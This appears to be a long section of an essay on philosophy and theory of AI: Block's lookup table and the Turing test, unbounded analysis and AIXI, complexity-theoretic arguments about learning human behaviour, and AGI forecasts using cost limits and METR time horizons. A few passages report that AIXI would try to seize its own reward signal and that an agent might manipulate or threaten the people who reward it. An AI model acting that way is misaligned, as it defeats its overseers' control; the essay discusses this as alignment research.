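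The reply works only against people who define intelligence by behaviour. McDermott quotes two philosophers, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never did. On their reading, he claimed only that in the actual world, where there are no such tables, a machine that does well in his game thinks. People who use a behavioural standard to grade real AI systems can say the same, but those who claim that intelligence consists of successful behaviour need another answer.

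### Compact programs

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a lookup table uses memory to avoid computation. Several replies to Block rely on how much memory this takes, since the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

A schoolchild who can multiply any two ten-digit numbers can't have memorised the answers, because there are nearly $10^{20}$ such pairs. She must have a method, and the method is short because it uses the patterns in multiplication. A program that can talk sensibly about anything and still fit on a real computer must likewise use patterns in language and in the world. It presumably needs some way to represent concepts, draw conclusions and learn.

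Aaronson discusses this reply in connection with the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could hold a conversation without understanding a word. Searle's critics answered that he had encouraged readers to picture something as simple as a giant table, and that a compact program would be different. Aaronson is reluctant to endorse this answer but finds it "extremely interesting", because it would mean that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth helps determine whether a system has a mind.

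Aaronson uses the table to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that computers can never do everything a human mathematician can. A finite table could in principle reproduce any conversation of limited length, so nobody can claim that a computer could never pass Turing's test. A sceptic would have to claim that any program that passes needs astronomical resources, either to run it or to find it, and Aaronson sees little prospect of proving that.

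Dowe and Hajek (1997) made compactness a requirement in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*. As McDermott describes their proposal, a program must also be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. They called a 1998 version a "non-behavioural" extension of the test. The label is accurate because typed replies don't reveal how a machine stores what it knows.

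The requirement has to apply to the machine's actual storage. If a short program had generated the whole table, the table's Kolmogorov complexity would be low, even if the table itself filled many universes. A rule that required only a short description would then not exclude Block's machine.

### A conversation too long for any table

Shieber agrees with Block that the machine is conceivable, and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a test can still rule the machine out, given a weak assumption about physics.

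An interrogator sees only a sample of what a machine can do. To infer a general capacity from that sample, Shieber borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party questions another, partly at random, until a false claim is very unlikely to have survived. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, more than half of the board is probably red.

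Suppose a machine could reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible tests. The chance that it would succeed in more than three-quarters of $k$ randomly chosen tests is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A machine that does this well almost certainly has the general capacity. If it works by lookup, it must therefore store at least half of the full table, which is still exponentially large.

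Shieber then considers how large a table the universe could hold, starting with a generous limit of $10^{200}$ bits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 670, so no table could cover more than about 670 characters, or 140 words. A person says that much in less than a minute. The limit counts only the interrogator's words, so a conversation in which both sides talk equally would take a little longer. If the universe could hold $10^{1,200}$ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports that a later calculation, which also accounts for how fast information can travel, reduces the limit to a few seconds.

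The interrogator must choose questions that the machine's developers couldn't predict. Otherwise a small table is enough to pass. Shieber compares the result to a rigged demonstration that impresses only the spectators. A published examination has the same weakness, because a developer could easily build a table for a few thousand known questions.

### Evidence of intelligence, or part of its meaning?

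Block anticipated the proposal that intelligence requires sensible replies without exponential growth. He called it a surrender, because it adds a condition about a machine's insides. He also thought it faced a dilemma. If a machine only has to delay exponential growth until it has passed the test, some variant of his table might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human brains may also only delay it.

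Shieber largely escapes the dilemma by comparing the length of the conversation with the logarithm of the machine's storage. A table needs a separate entry for each possible series of remarks, so it can't handle a conversation longer than this logarithm allows. People can go far beyond that limit. If a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses and each stores ten bits, the logarithm is about 50, which a person exceeds by coping with more than about ten words. It makes no difference whether the brain would run into exponential growth in a conversation lasting a thousand years.

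A machine just over the limit could still be very simple. Block imagined a hybrid with a modest table and a set of tricks. In McDermott's example of such a trick, the machine stores the interrogator's name in a slot and inserts it when needed, rather than having a separate branch for every possible name. This makes the table much smaller without making the machine much cleverer. But a trillion-number language model that could converse through 10,000 characters of questions would be smaller than the corresponding table by a factor of about $10^{2,997}$. McDermott points out that nobody has proposed a way to shrink the table substantially without solving hard problems about language and knowledge. A long conversation is therefore much better evidence than one that barely exceeds the limit.

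Even a long conversation rules out only a lookup table. Block described another machine, which simulates every particle in a person's body and types whatever the person would have typed. Its storage need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and he thought it was arguably unintelligent. He later told Shieber that this claim went too far. Shieber claims only to have defeated the lookup-table argument against the test, and allows that another argument might succeed.

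The schoolchild's limited memory is excellent evidence that she has a method, but a small memory is not part of what it means to be able to multiply. If a creature had unlimited memory, its correct answers would not be good evidence of a method, and examiners would have to find out how it got them. A limit on a machine's size seems to work in the same way. It lets an interrogator use a real machine's replies to infer something about how it works inside, but Block's point about the concept of intelligence still stands.

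Making the limit part of what "intelligent" means has an odd result. Suppose engineers in an imaginary universe with unlimited storage take an intelligent program and attach $2^{10,000}$ bits of blank memory. By Shieber's standard, the machine now has to sustain a conversation of about 10,000 characters before it counts as intelligent, although the program hasn't changed. This is sensible as a rule about evidence, because an interrogator can't tell whether the extra memory is blank or holds a table, but it is hard to believe as an account of what intelligence is.

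The type of limit matters too. A limit on time would not exclude Table. A limit on memory or on the resources used to prepare Table would, but neither captures Block's own objection, which is that the machine does so little with a question.

### Accepting the table

Legg and Hutter respond to Block by accepting the conclusion he finds absurd. They count an agent as intelligent if it succeeds in a very wide range of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an extremely large table. They want to build powerful machines, so they care about how well a machine works. In their view, understanding matters to that aim only if it affects performance in some well-defined situation, and in that case their measure already reflects it.

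This is a reasonable answer for an engineer, but Legg and Hutter also rely on ordinary judgments about intelligence, as in their example of the rat with human abilities. According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears Block's argument agrees with him, so ordinary judgment contradicts Legg and Hutter's view of the lookup table. They could say that a simple and precise theory justifies accepting a few counterintuitive results, but then the rat example would also be weaker support for their theory. They must also accept that a list produced by a cosmic accident would be as intelligent as the person whose replies it matched.

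McDermott tries to show that calling the table intelligent isn't absurd, by asking how anyone could make it. Block imagined people writing the replies. Suppose an actor pretends to be Aunt Bertha. That is cheating, because the interrogator is talking to a person. Now suppose a crowd of actors prepares a reply to every possible next remark, and the interrogator receives the one that fits. The interrogator is still talking to actors, with a delay. The crowd could prepare replies two turns ahead, then three, then for the whole hour, and McDermott finds no point at which this stops being cheating. He therefore excludes any table made this way.

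His alternative starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to be as intelligent as she is. Software called a compiler can make a program run faster, often by replacing a calculation with its result when the inputs are known in advance. An hour allows only a finite number of possible remarks, so a compiler with unlimited time and space could work out the program's reply to every possible first remark, then to every possible second remark, and so on. The finished program would give the same replies as the original, but it would be a list of instructions to type one thing if the interrogator has typed another, which amounts to Block's table. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program stopped being intelligent, so he thinks nobody can dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too, though it lasts only an hour.

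He is right that Block's comparison with a toaster draws attention to the simple lookup mechanism, when nearly all of the machine's structure is in the table. But small steps can add up to a big change, just as a person can go bald one hair at a time. His reasoning about the actors also counts against him. The compiler has to run the model's reactions to every possible remark to prepare the replies, so any thinking happens then. The same reasoning would imply that the interrogator is talking to the model with a delay, and that the table is a recording.

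The finished table also differs internally from the original program. The program might record once that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and use that record whenever it was relevant. The table has no such record, only an enormous number of separate replies that contain the name. McDermott accepts this description but thinks the table still has the belief, because the replies already include every way the belief could affect an hour's conversation. Anyone who agrees must accept that a system can believe something without having a single process that uses the belief.

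Block's position also has a drawback. If two systems could give the same replies in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, then replies alone could never settle, even in principle, whether a system is intelligent, however long the conversation. Block wasn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine, though he thought the evidence from psychology was overwhelmingly against it. He also needs a fuller account of rich processing before anyone can apply his view to a real AI system. An examiner may be able to show that a language model is far too small to be a lookup table, but that doesn't establish whether its processing is rich enough to count as intelligent.

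## Do results about unlimited computation apply to limited machines?

Block was testing a definition, so it didn't matter to his argument that nobody could build his lookup table. Researchers who want to build AI systems, or to keep them safe, need another reason to study machines that could never run. Yudkowsky has defended the practice at length under the name "unbounded analysis", which means working out what a program would do with far more computing power than the physical world allows.

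### Poe, Shannon and the chess machine

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He concluded, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also thought he could show with mathematical certainty that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the last because the opponent may do anything.

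Poe had noticed that the huge number of possible continuations makes chess hard for a computer, but he had no idea how a machine could deal with them. Claude Shannon explained how in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. A program can list every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every game, then work backwards to find the best move. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

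No computer could finish the list, because with about 30 legal moves a turn and 80 turns in a game, there are about $10^{118}$ lines of play. Shannon therefore described programs that look only a few moves ahead and estimate how good each position is, for example by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice, before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

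Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power is confused about what solving it involves. A faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he didn't know what a machine would have to do to play chess. Shannon's search needed too much computation to run, but it showed what a chess program has to do, and later programmers could look for ways to do it with less computation.

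The same test identifies definitions that only look precise. Suppose a philosopher defines the ideal chess program as the one that always picks the move with the greatest "goodness", and represents goodness with a Greek letter. A programmer could not write the code, even for an unlimited computer, because the philosopher hasn't specified how to calculate goodness.

Yudkowsky is mainly interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When he wrote, nobody knew how to write a program that would be reliably benevolent even with unlimited computing power, and he thought that starting with efficiency would only complicate the problem. It is also easier to argue about an agent's consequences when the agent is fully specified. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could claim to have meant a different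 agent.

Precision did not fully settle that argument. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) accepted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. But he expected AIXI not to tamper with the reward signal itself if its rewards depended on its survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs.

### Ways to simplify too much

Yudkowsky admits several pitfalls. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a test run would catch may survive. A theorist can also simplify away the problem that needed explaining. For example, suppose an AI system designs its own successor and needs to check that the successor will keep its goals. With unlimited computing power, the system could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it will ever do, but only if the system is larger than the successor, so this method works only for building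 something weaker. The simplified version leaves out the hard part, which is how to trust a mind one can't fully predict.

Another mistake is to represent the unsolved part of a problem with a symbol and carry on as if it were solved. AIXI's formula treats the agent as separate from the world, so it doesn't cover an agent that might drop an anvil on its own computer. A theorist could add a term for "all effects on the agent's own hardware", but that doesn't help solve the problem unless somebody can say how to calculate the term. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign of this mistake if a paper was too easy to write. The gap in AIXI has since narrowed. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory covers agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other agents like themselves.

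### Treating computing power as free

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a related case in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020). Computing power and data are both growing fast, so he treats them like petrol stations on a drive from New York to Los Angeles, which are so common that the driver can ignore them when planning the route. In an electric car, the charging points might determine the route. With unlimited computing power and data, researchers already know in principle how to make the best possible predictions, by weighing every hypothesis against the evidence as AIXI does. Wentworth argues that whatever can still go wrong with such a predictor is likely to be the hard part of alignment.

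In the comments, Donald Hobson gave a different reason for assuming unlimited computing power. He thought the assumption was useful mainly for separating the parts of a problem that can be solved on their own. As an efficient algorithm gets more resources, it often approaches a simpler algorithm that assumes unlimited computing power, and the simpler one is usually easier to find. For instance, brute-force search is simpler than the methods engineers use to train neural networks.

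John Maxwell objected that some failures may appear only with unlimited computation. One hypothetical example is the "malign universal prior", in which some of the short programs that an ideal predictor considers contain agents that distort its predictions for their own ends. He found it unclear whether any algorithm would have this problem given enough computation, or whether it was specific to one impossible algorithm.

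Wentworth replied that a designer with unlimited computing power doesn't have to use it. If a problem goes away when the designer avoids the ideal predictor, it was an easy problem. He also explained that a machine with more resources can always run the program that worked with fewer, so removing a limit can never make a problem harder. If no solution exists with unlimited resources, none exists with limited ones. But a solution with unlimited resources doesn't guarantee one with limited resources. Shannon's exhaustive search, for example, solves chess only on a machine that nobody can build.

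This logic holds as long as only the problem-solver gets the extra computing power. Suppose two strangers want to exchange secrets over a line that an eavesdropper can hear. On ordinary computers they can use public-key encryption, which relies on calculations too long for the eavesdropper to finish. If everyone has unlimited computing power, the eavesdropper can break the code, so removing the limit makes the strangers' problem unsolvable. Removing it could also make alignment harder, because people may have to supervise a system that is working against them, so a theorist has to say which side gets the unlimited computing power.

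### When the limits contain all the difficulty

Hutter observed that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess, but not to drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, but for problems like chess, limited computing power may be the only difficulty.

Codebreaking shows how a result about unlimited computation can fail to apply to limited machines. In the RSA system, the public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. An unlimited computer can try every possible divisor, which takes up to about $10^{300}$ attempts for a 600-digit key. Better methods exist, but on conventional computers they are still far too slow for a key of that size. Hutter points out that AIXI would need very little information to learn to decrypt the messages,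 because the instruction "find the factors" is short. He considers this separation of learning from computation one of the insights that made an elegant theory possible, but it leaves out the computation, which is the codebreaker's entire task.

Hutter constructed a version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, that a computer could run in principle. The user sets a maximum program length $l$, a maximum running time $t$ for each round, and a maximum proof length. Before it starts acting, AIXI*tl* generates every string of symbols of the permitted proof length. It keeps those that prove that a program never overestimates the reward it can expect, and discards any program longer than $l$.

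In each round, AIXI*tl* runs all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps each. Every program outputs an action and a figure for the reward it can count on, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest figure. Without the proofs, a program could be chosen because its figure was too high. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well, judged by these figures, as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

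The computation in each round is of the order of

$$2^l \times t$$

because there are about $2^l$ programs to run. A program of 1,000 bits is no longer than 125 characters of text, yet $2^{1{,}000}$ is about $10^{301}$. If each program runs for one second, a single round takes about $3 \times 10^{293}$ years. Turning every atom in the observable universe into a computer a billion times as fast would reduce this to about $3 \times 10^{204}$ years.

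Growth in computing power hardly helps a method that has to search every program. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as better and more numerous chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, which would let AIXI*tl* consider programs only 33 bits longer.

The preparation is even slower. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs, and checking every candidate proof of length $l_P$ takes on the order of $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ steps. For proofs of 10,000 bits, that is about $10^{3{,}018}$ steps.

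The guarantee also covers only programs that can justify their choices. A large language model presumably couldn't prove anything useful about its future rewards, so the only estimate it could safely give is zero. AIXI*tl* would match that estimate but might not act as well as the model.

AIXI*tl* is computable but not usable in practice. For any fixed $l$, the factor $2^l$ is a constant, so an analysis that leaves out constant factors leaves it out too. Russell and Subramanian's looser standard of bounded optimality carries the same risk, which is why they cared about the size of their constant. A designer has to find a good program without trying them all, and AIXI*tl* doesn't provide a way to do that. According to Genewein and colleagues, adding computing power to brute-force search fails on virtually every realistic problem, including chess. Progress has come from better search, guided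 by good starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of which options look promising. This history fits Wang's warning that limited systems need not converge on unlimited ones.

Theorists can sometimes adapt a theory of unlimited computation to limited machines, but they may need a strong assumption. AIXI predicts using a method called Solomonoff induction. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima constructed a version of this method that runs in polynomial time. They assume that a computer can efficiently compute a form of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only programs with limited running time. Most cryptographers would expect this assumption to be false, because anyone who could compute this quickly could tell pseudorandom digits from truly random ones, which would break much of modern encryption.

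### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Theorists can also start from limited machines and prove what they can't do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they argue that nobody can find such a program by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

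Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the ways people behave in them, and the examples contain no errors or bias. She can use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is sure to exist, and it may be one that runs quickly. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length $K$, that beats random guessing by some margin:

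$$p(n) - \frac{h}{b} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p(n)$ is the chance that the program does something a person might do, in a randomly drawn situation that takes up to $n$ bits to describe. A person might choose any of $h$ of the $b$ possible behaviours in that situation, so random guessing succeeds with probability $h/b$. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than $1/n^k$ for some fixed $k$. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human, and the margin is $1/n^2$, then for situations of 100 bits the program needs to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia needs to succeed only with non-negligible probability, not on every attempt.

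van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It states that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can complete it in polynomial time. They prove it by way of another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which.

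Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. That program should do better than guessing if a perfect program exists, but can't if none exists. Repeating the test enough times would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and reliably.

But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had shown that learning programs in this sense is NP-hard. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast, randomised way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all complexity theorists believe that there is no such way to solve them, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Dr Ingenia has no fast learning method.

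Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can claim AGI is inevitable, because that would require a workable procedure for producing it. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only until somebody tests them rigorously. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could make and join the pieces with little computation, they could also build the whole with little computation.

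### Which data the theorem is about

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows it to be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is among the things such methods can't learn.

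To show that something must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The same proof then implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also apply to sorting pictures into light and dark ones.

He compares the mistake to calling a logic puzzle hard because some puzzles in its family are hard. In the satisfiability problem, a solver must set on-off switches so that every rule on a list is met. The general problem is NP-hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if each rule mentions only two switches. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain objects with edges. A learning method with suitable built-in tendencies can use this structure, as image-recognition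 networks do.

The most promising way to repair the proof is to argue that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, the data might include the outputs of functions designed to be impossible to learn, such as those used in cryptography. Guerzhoy answers that people can hold very little in their heads. If the data include the intermediate steps they write down, learning may become much easier. Without those steps, the task may be hard for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody can predict a message in a secret code without the key. He claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

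Children also make the theorem difficult to apply, because they learn to behave like people in about twenty years, from limited experience, and the theorem is supposed to cover every method. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gives children a head start, and that engineers may never find an equally good starting point. That may be true, but the proof doesn't establish it.

### What AI systems have done since

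The standard in the theorem is so low that ordinary chatbots appear to meet it. There are about $10^{143}$ ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces. Shannon's estimate of one bit per character implies that only about $10^{30}$ of these are plausible English, so a random string has less than one chance in $10^{113}$ of being a sensible reply. A chatbot that replied sensibly 1 per cent of the time would do far better than random guessing.

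Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless write that the systems people build in practice don't meet this standard, citing rigorous tests in which AI systems make errors that people don't. But a system could make such errors in 40 per cent of situations and still do far better than chance. They could instead argue that systems fail the standard only in much more complex situations, but then the theorem would give no reason to call today's systems decoys in the situations they already handle.

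They also predicted that performance could not scale up to human-level complexity, but progress since 2024 is strong evidence against this. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that converted a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. These results suggest that the data engineers actually use are of the learnable kind. They don't show that the systems think as people do, and they don't affect the mathematics of the theorem.

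### A hardness conjecture that turned out to be false

An argument from computational hardness is only as good as the conjectures behind it, and one of the best known fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns the version of the switch puzzle with three switches in each rule, known as 3SAT. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches, $n$. Papers from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude refuted it. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of

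$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. "Eventually" is important here. The same paper calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3SAT puzzles with fewer than about $2^{6{,}000}$ switches. That is roughly $10^{1{,}806}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever write down a puzzle on which the discovery saves time. A result about limited computation can be as remote from real machines as one about AIXI.

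The gain also applies only to some problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation gives faster algorithms for many problems that translate compactly into 3SAT. But it reports no known similar speed-up for a group of network problems, most of which require the chosen points to be connected to one another. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes that theorists rely instead on a weaker conjecture from 1990. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can solve the general switch puzzle in $2^{L^c}$ steps, where $L$ is the length of the puzzle's description and $c$ is any fixed number below 1.

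The Ingenia Theorem assumes that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method. The refutation does not contradict this assumption, because the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) likewise explains that the result would not establish that P equals NP, that is, that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

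It does weaken any claim about how fast the resources needed for learning must grow. If P ≠ NP, as is usually believed, NP-hardness rules out polynomial growth, but it doesn't imply exponential growth. Theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue for exponential growth. Van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that human-level learning must consume "astronomical" resources therefore needs more support than their theorem provides. Guerzhoy's objection is more serious, because it would hold whether or not these conjectures are true.

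### Ceilings and working methods

AIXI has mainly given researchers an upper limit on performance. No agent, including any real machine, can beat its average score. Genewein and colleagues use this limit to describe the greatest possible data efficiency of any intelligent system, including a superintelligence. On the same kind of average, Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction errors of any method, however much computing power the other methods use. The limit depends on the choice of reference machine and applies only to the average. On a particular set of tests, a specialised system such as a large language model may do better than AIXI, although AIXI would overtake it as the range of tests grew.

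An upper limit this high rules out very little. Genewein and colleagues also list limits from physics, logic and complexity theory, and acknowledge that these are not enough to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

They do find the theory somewhat encouraging for current methods. Training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation to ideal prediction, and adding planning to such a model roughly follows AIXI's design. They call these arguments incomplete and admit that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

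Work on limited machines has produced more practical results than work on unlimited ones. Alpha-beta pruning made chess programs stronger on the computers of the day, and public-key encryption protects messages because real eavesdroppers have limited computers. Negative results about limited machines need more care, because a proof about the hardest possible data may not apply to the data an engineer has.

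Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't translate directly into instructions for building a modern engine. It does set a maximum efficiency for every heat engine, including ones nobody has designed. But drivers still have to measure how far a car will go on a litre of petrol.

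## How the choice of budget changes forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived

A forecast of AGI needs a test that somebody could apply on the predicted date. The same machine might pass several years earlier or later, depending on how much money and time the test allows and how often the machine has to succeed.

### What surveys and forecasting sites ask

One well-known survey of AI researchers included a limit on cost in its definitions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. Other respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and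 more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance of that only by 2116.

Both questions include the words "more cheaply", so that condition can't explain the 69-year gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The respondents evidently found it harder to imagine automating whole jobs than individual tasks. No version of the survey left out "more cheaply", so we can't tell from it how much later that condition made the forecast dates.

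These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. They were unstable even at the time, since the forecast date for the same question about machine intelligence had been 2060 only a year earlier.

The forecasting site Metaculus has used more concrete tests. Its question about "weakly general" AI limits the system's experience. Among other things, the system must explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, and do well in a school mathematics exam with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. A harder question, about the first general AI system, requires it to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car. The Turing test limits how slowly the system can reply, since it is a conversation, but the question doesn't limit how much the computing costs or how long the system takes to build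 the car. From early 2023 to early 2026, the typical forecast for the harder question ranged between about 2030 and 2034.

Those dates are much earlier than the survey's 2047, but the missing cost limit is only one possible reason. The tests also cover fewer tasks, and people who answer questions on a forecasting site are not a sample of AI researchers.

### Waiting for the price to fall

Suppose an AI system can do a certain job today, but only with a billion dollars' worth of computation. A definition that ignores cost counts the job as done. A definition with a limit of $100,000 doesn't count it until the cost has fallen by a factor of 10,000. If the cost falls from $C_0$ to $C$ and divides by $r$ every year, the wait in years is

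$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C)}{\ln r}$$

Genewein and colleagues give several estimates of $r$. Their cautious figure for the cost of computation is 4, because hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year and more efficient software contributes a factor of at least 3. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen faster than that since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one analysis they cite and by an average factor of 13 in another, which covered tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

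| Limit on cost | 4 times cheaper a year | 10 times | 13 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |
| $100,000 | 6.6 years | 4.0 years | 3.6 years |
| $1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.0 years | 5.4 years |

If this job were the last one a system needed for AGI, a limit of $100,000 would delay AGI's arrival by 3.6 to 6.6 years. Most differences between a machine's cost and a worker's wage are much smaller. A machine that costs 20 times as much as a worker would cost the same as the worker in 1.2 years at the fastest rate and 2.2 years at the slowest.

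The calculation assumes that the job stays the same and that the trend continues. If costs fell fourfold a year for five years and then stopped, the job would still cost about $1 million. It also assumes that a huge project becomes cheaper as quickly as the benchmark questions did. This is most doubtful for the factor of 13, because competition between suppliers produced some of that fall, and suppliers can't sell below cost forever.

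Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced systems might need much more computation, and that developers might use new computing capacity for research instead of serving customers. Some jobs also involve an opponent. As cyberattacks become cheaper, for example, defenders may have to spend more, so the amount of work needed to defend a network isn't fixed.

Cheaper computation doesn't necessarily produce faster results. If a project takes six months because each step depends on the one before, it will miss a one-week deadline even if computation becomes cheaper. A definition that limits both money and time therefore needs a separate forecast for each.

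### METR's time horizons

Many forecasters now rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

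The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. It can be written

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time at which the agent succeeds half the time and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does solving a thousand one-hour problems count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour.

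The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer. An employee who knew the code might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and a computer can score them.

In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the models' time horizons. Although the models hadn't changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

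Very capable models soon reached the end of this scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that in January, when the best horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours from those tasks were unreliable.

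METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is well above Cotra's median and equal to her 80th percentile, though the new figure comes from a different set of tasks.

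At that rate, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. At the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 40 months. Both calculations treat every doubling as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond that the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

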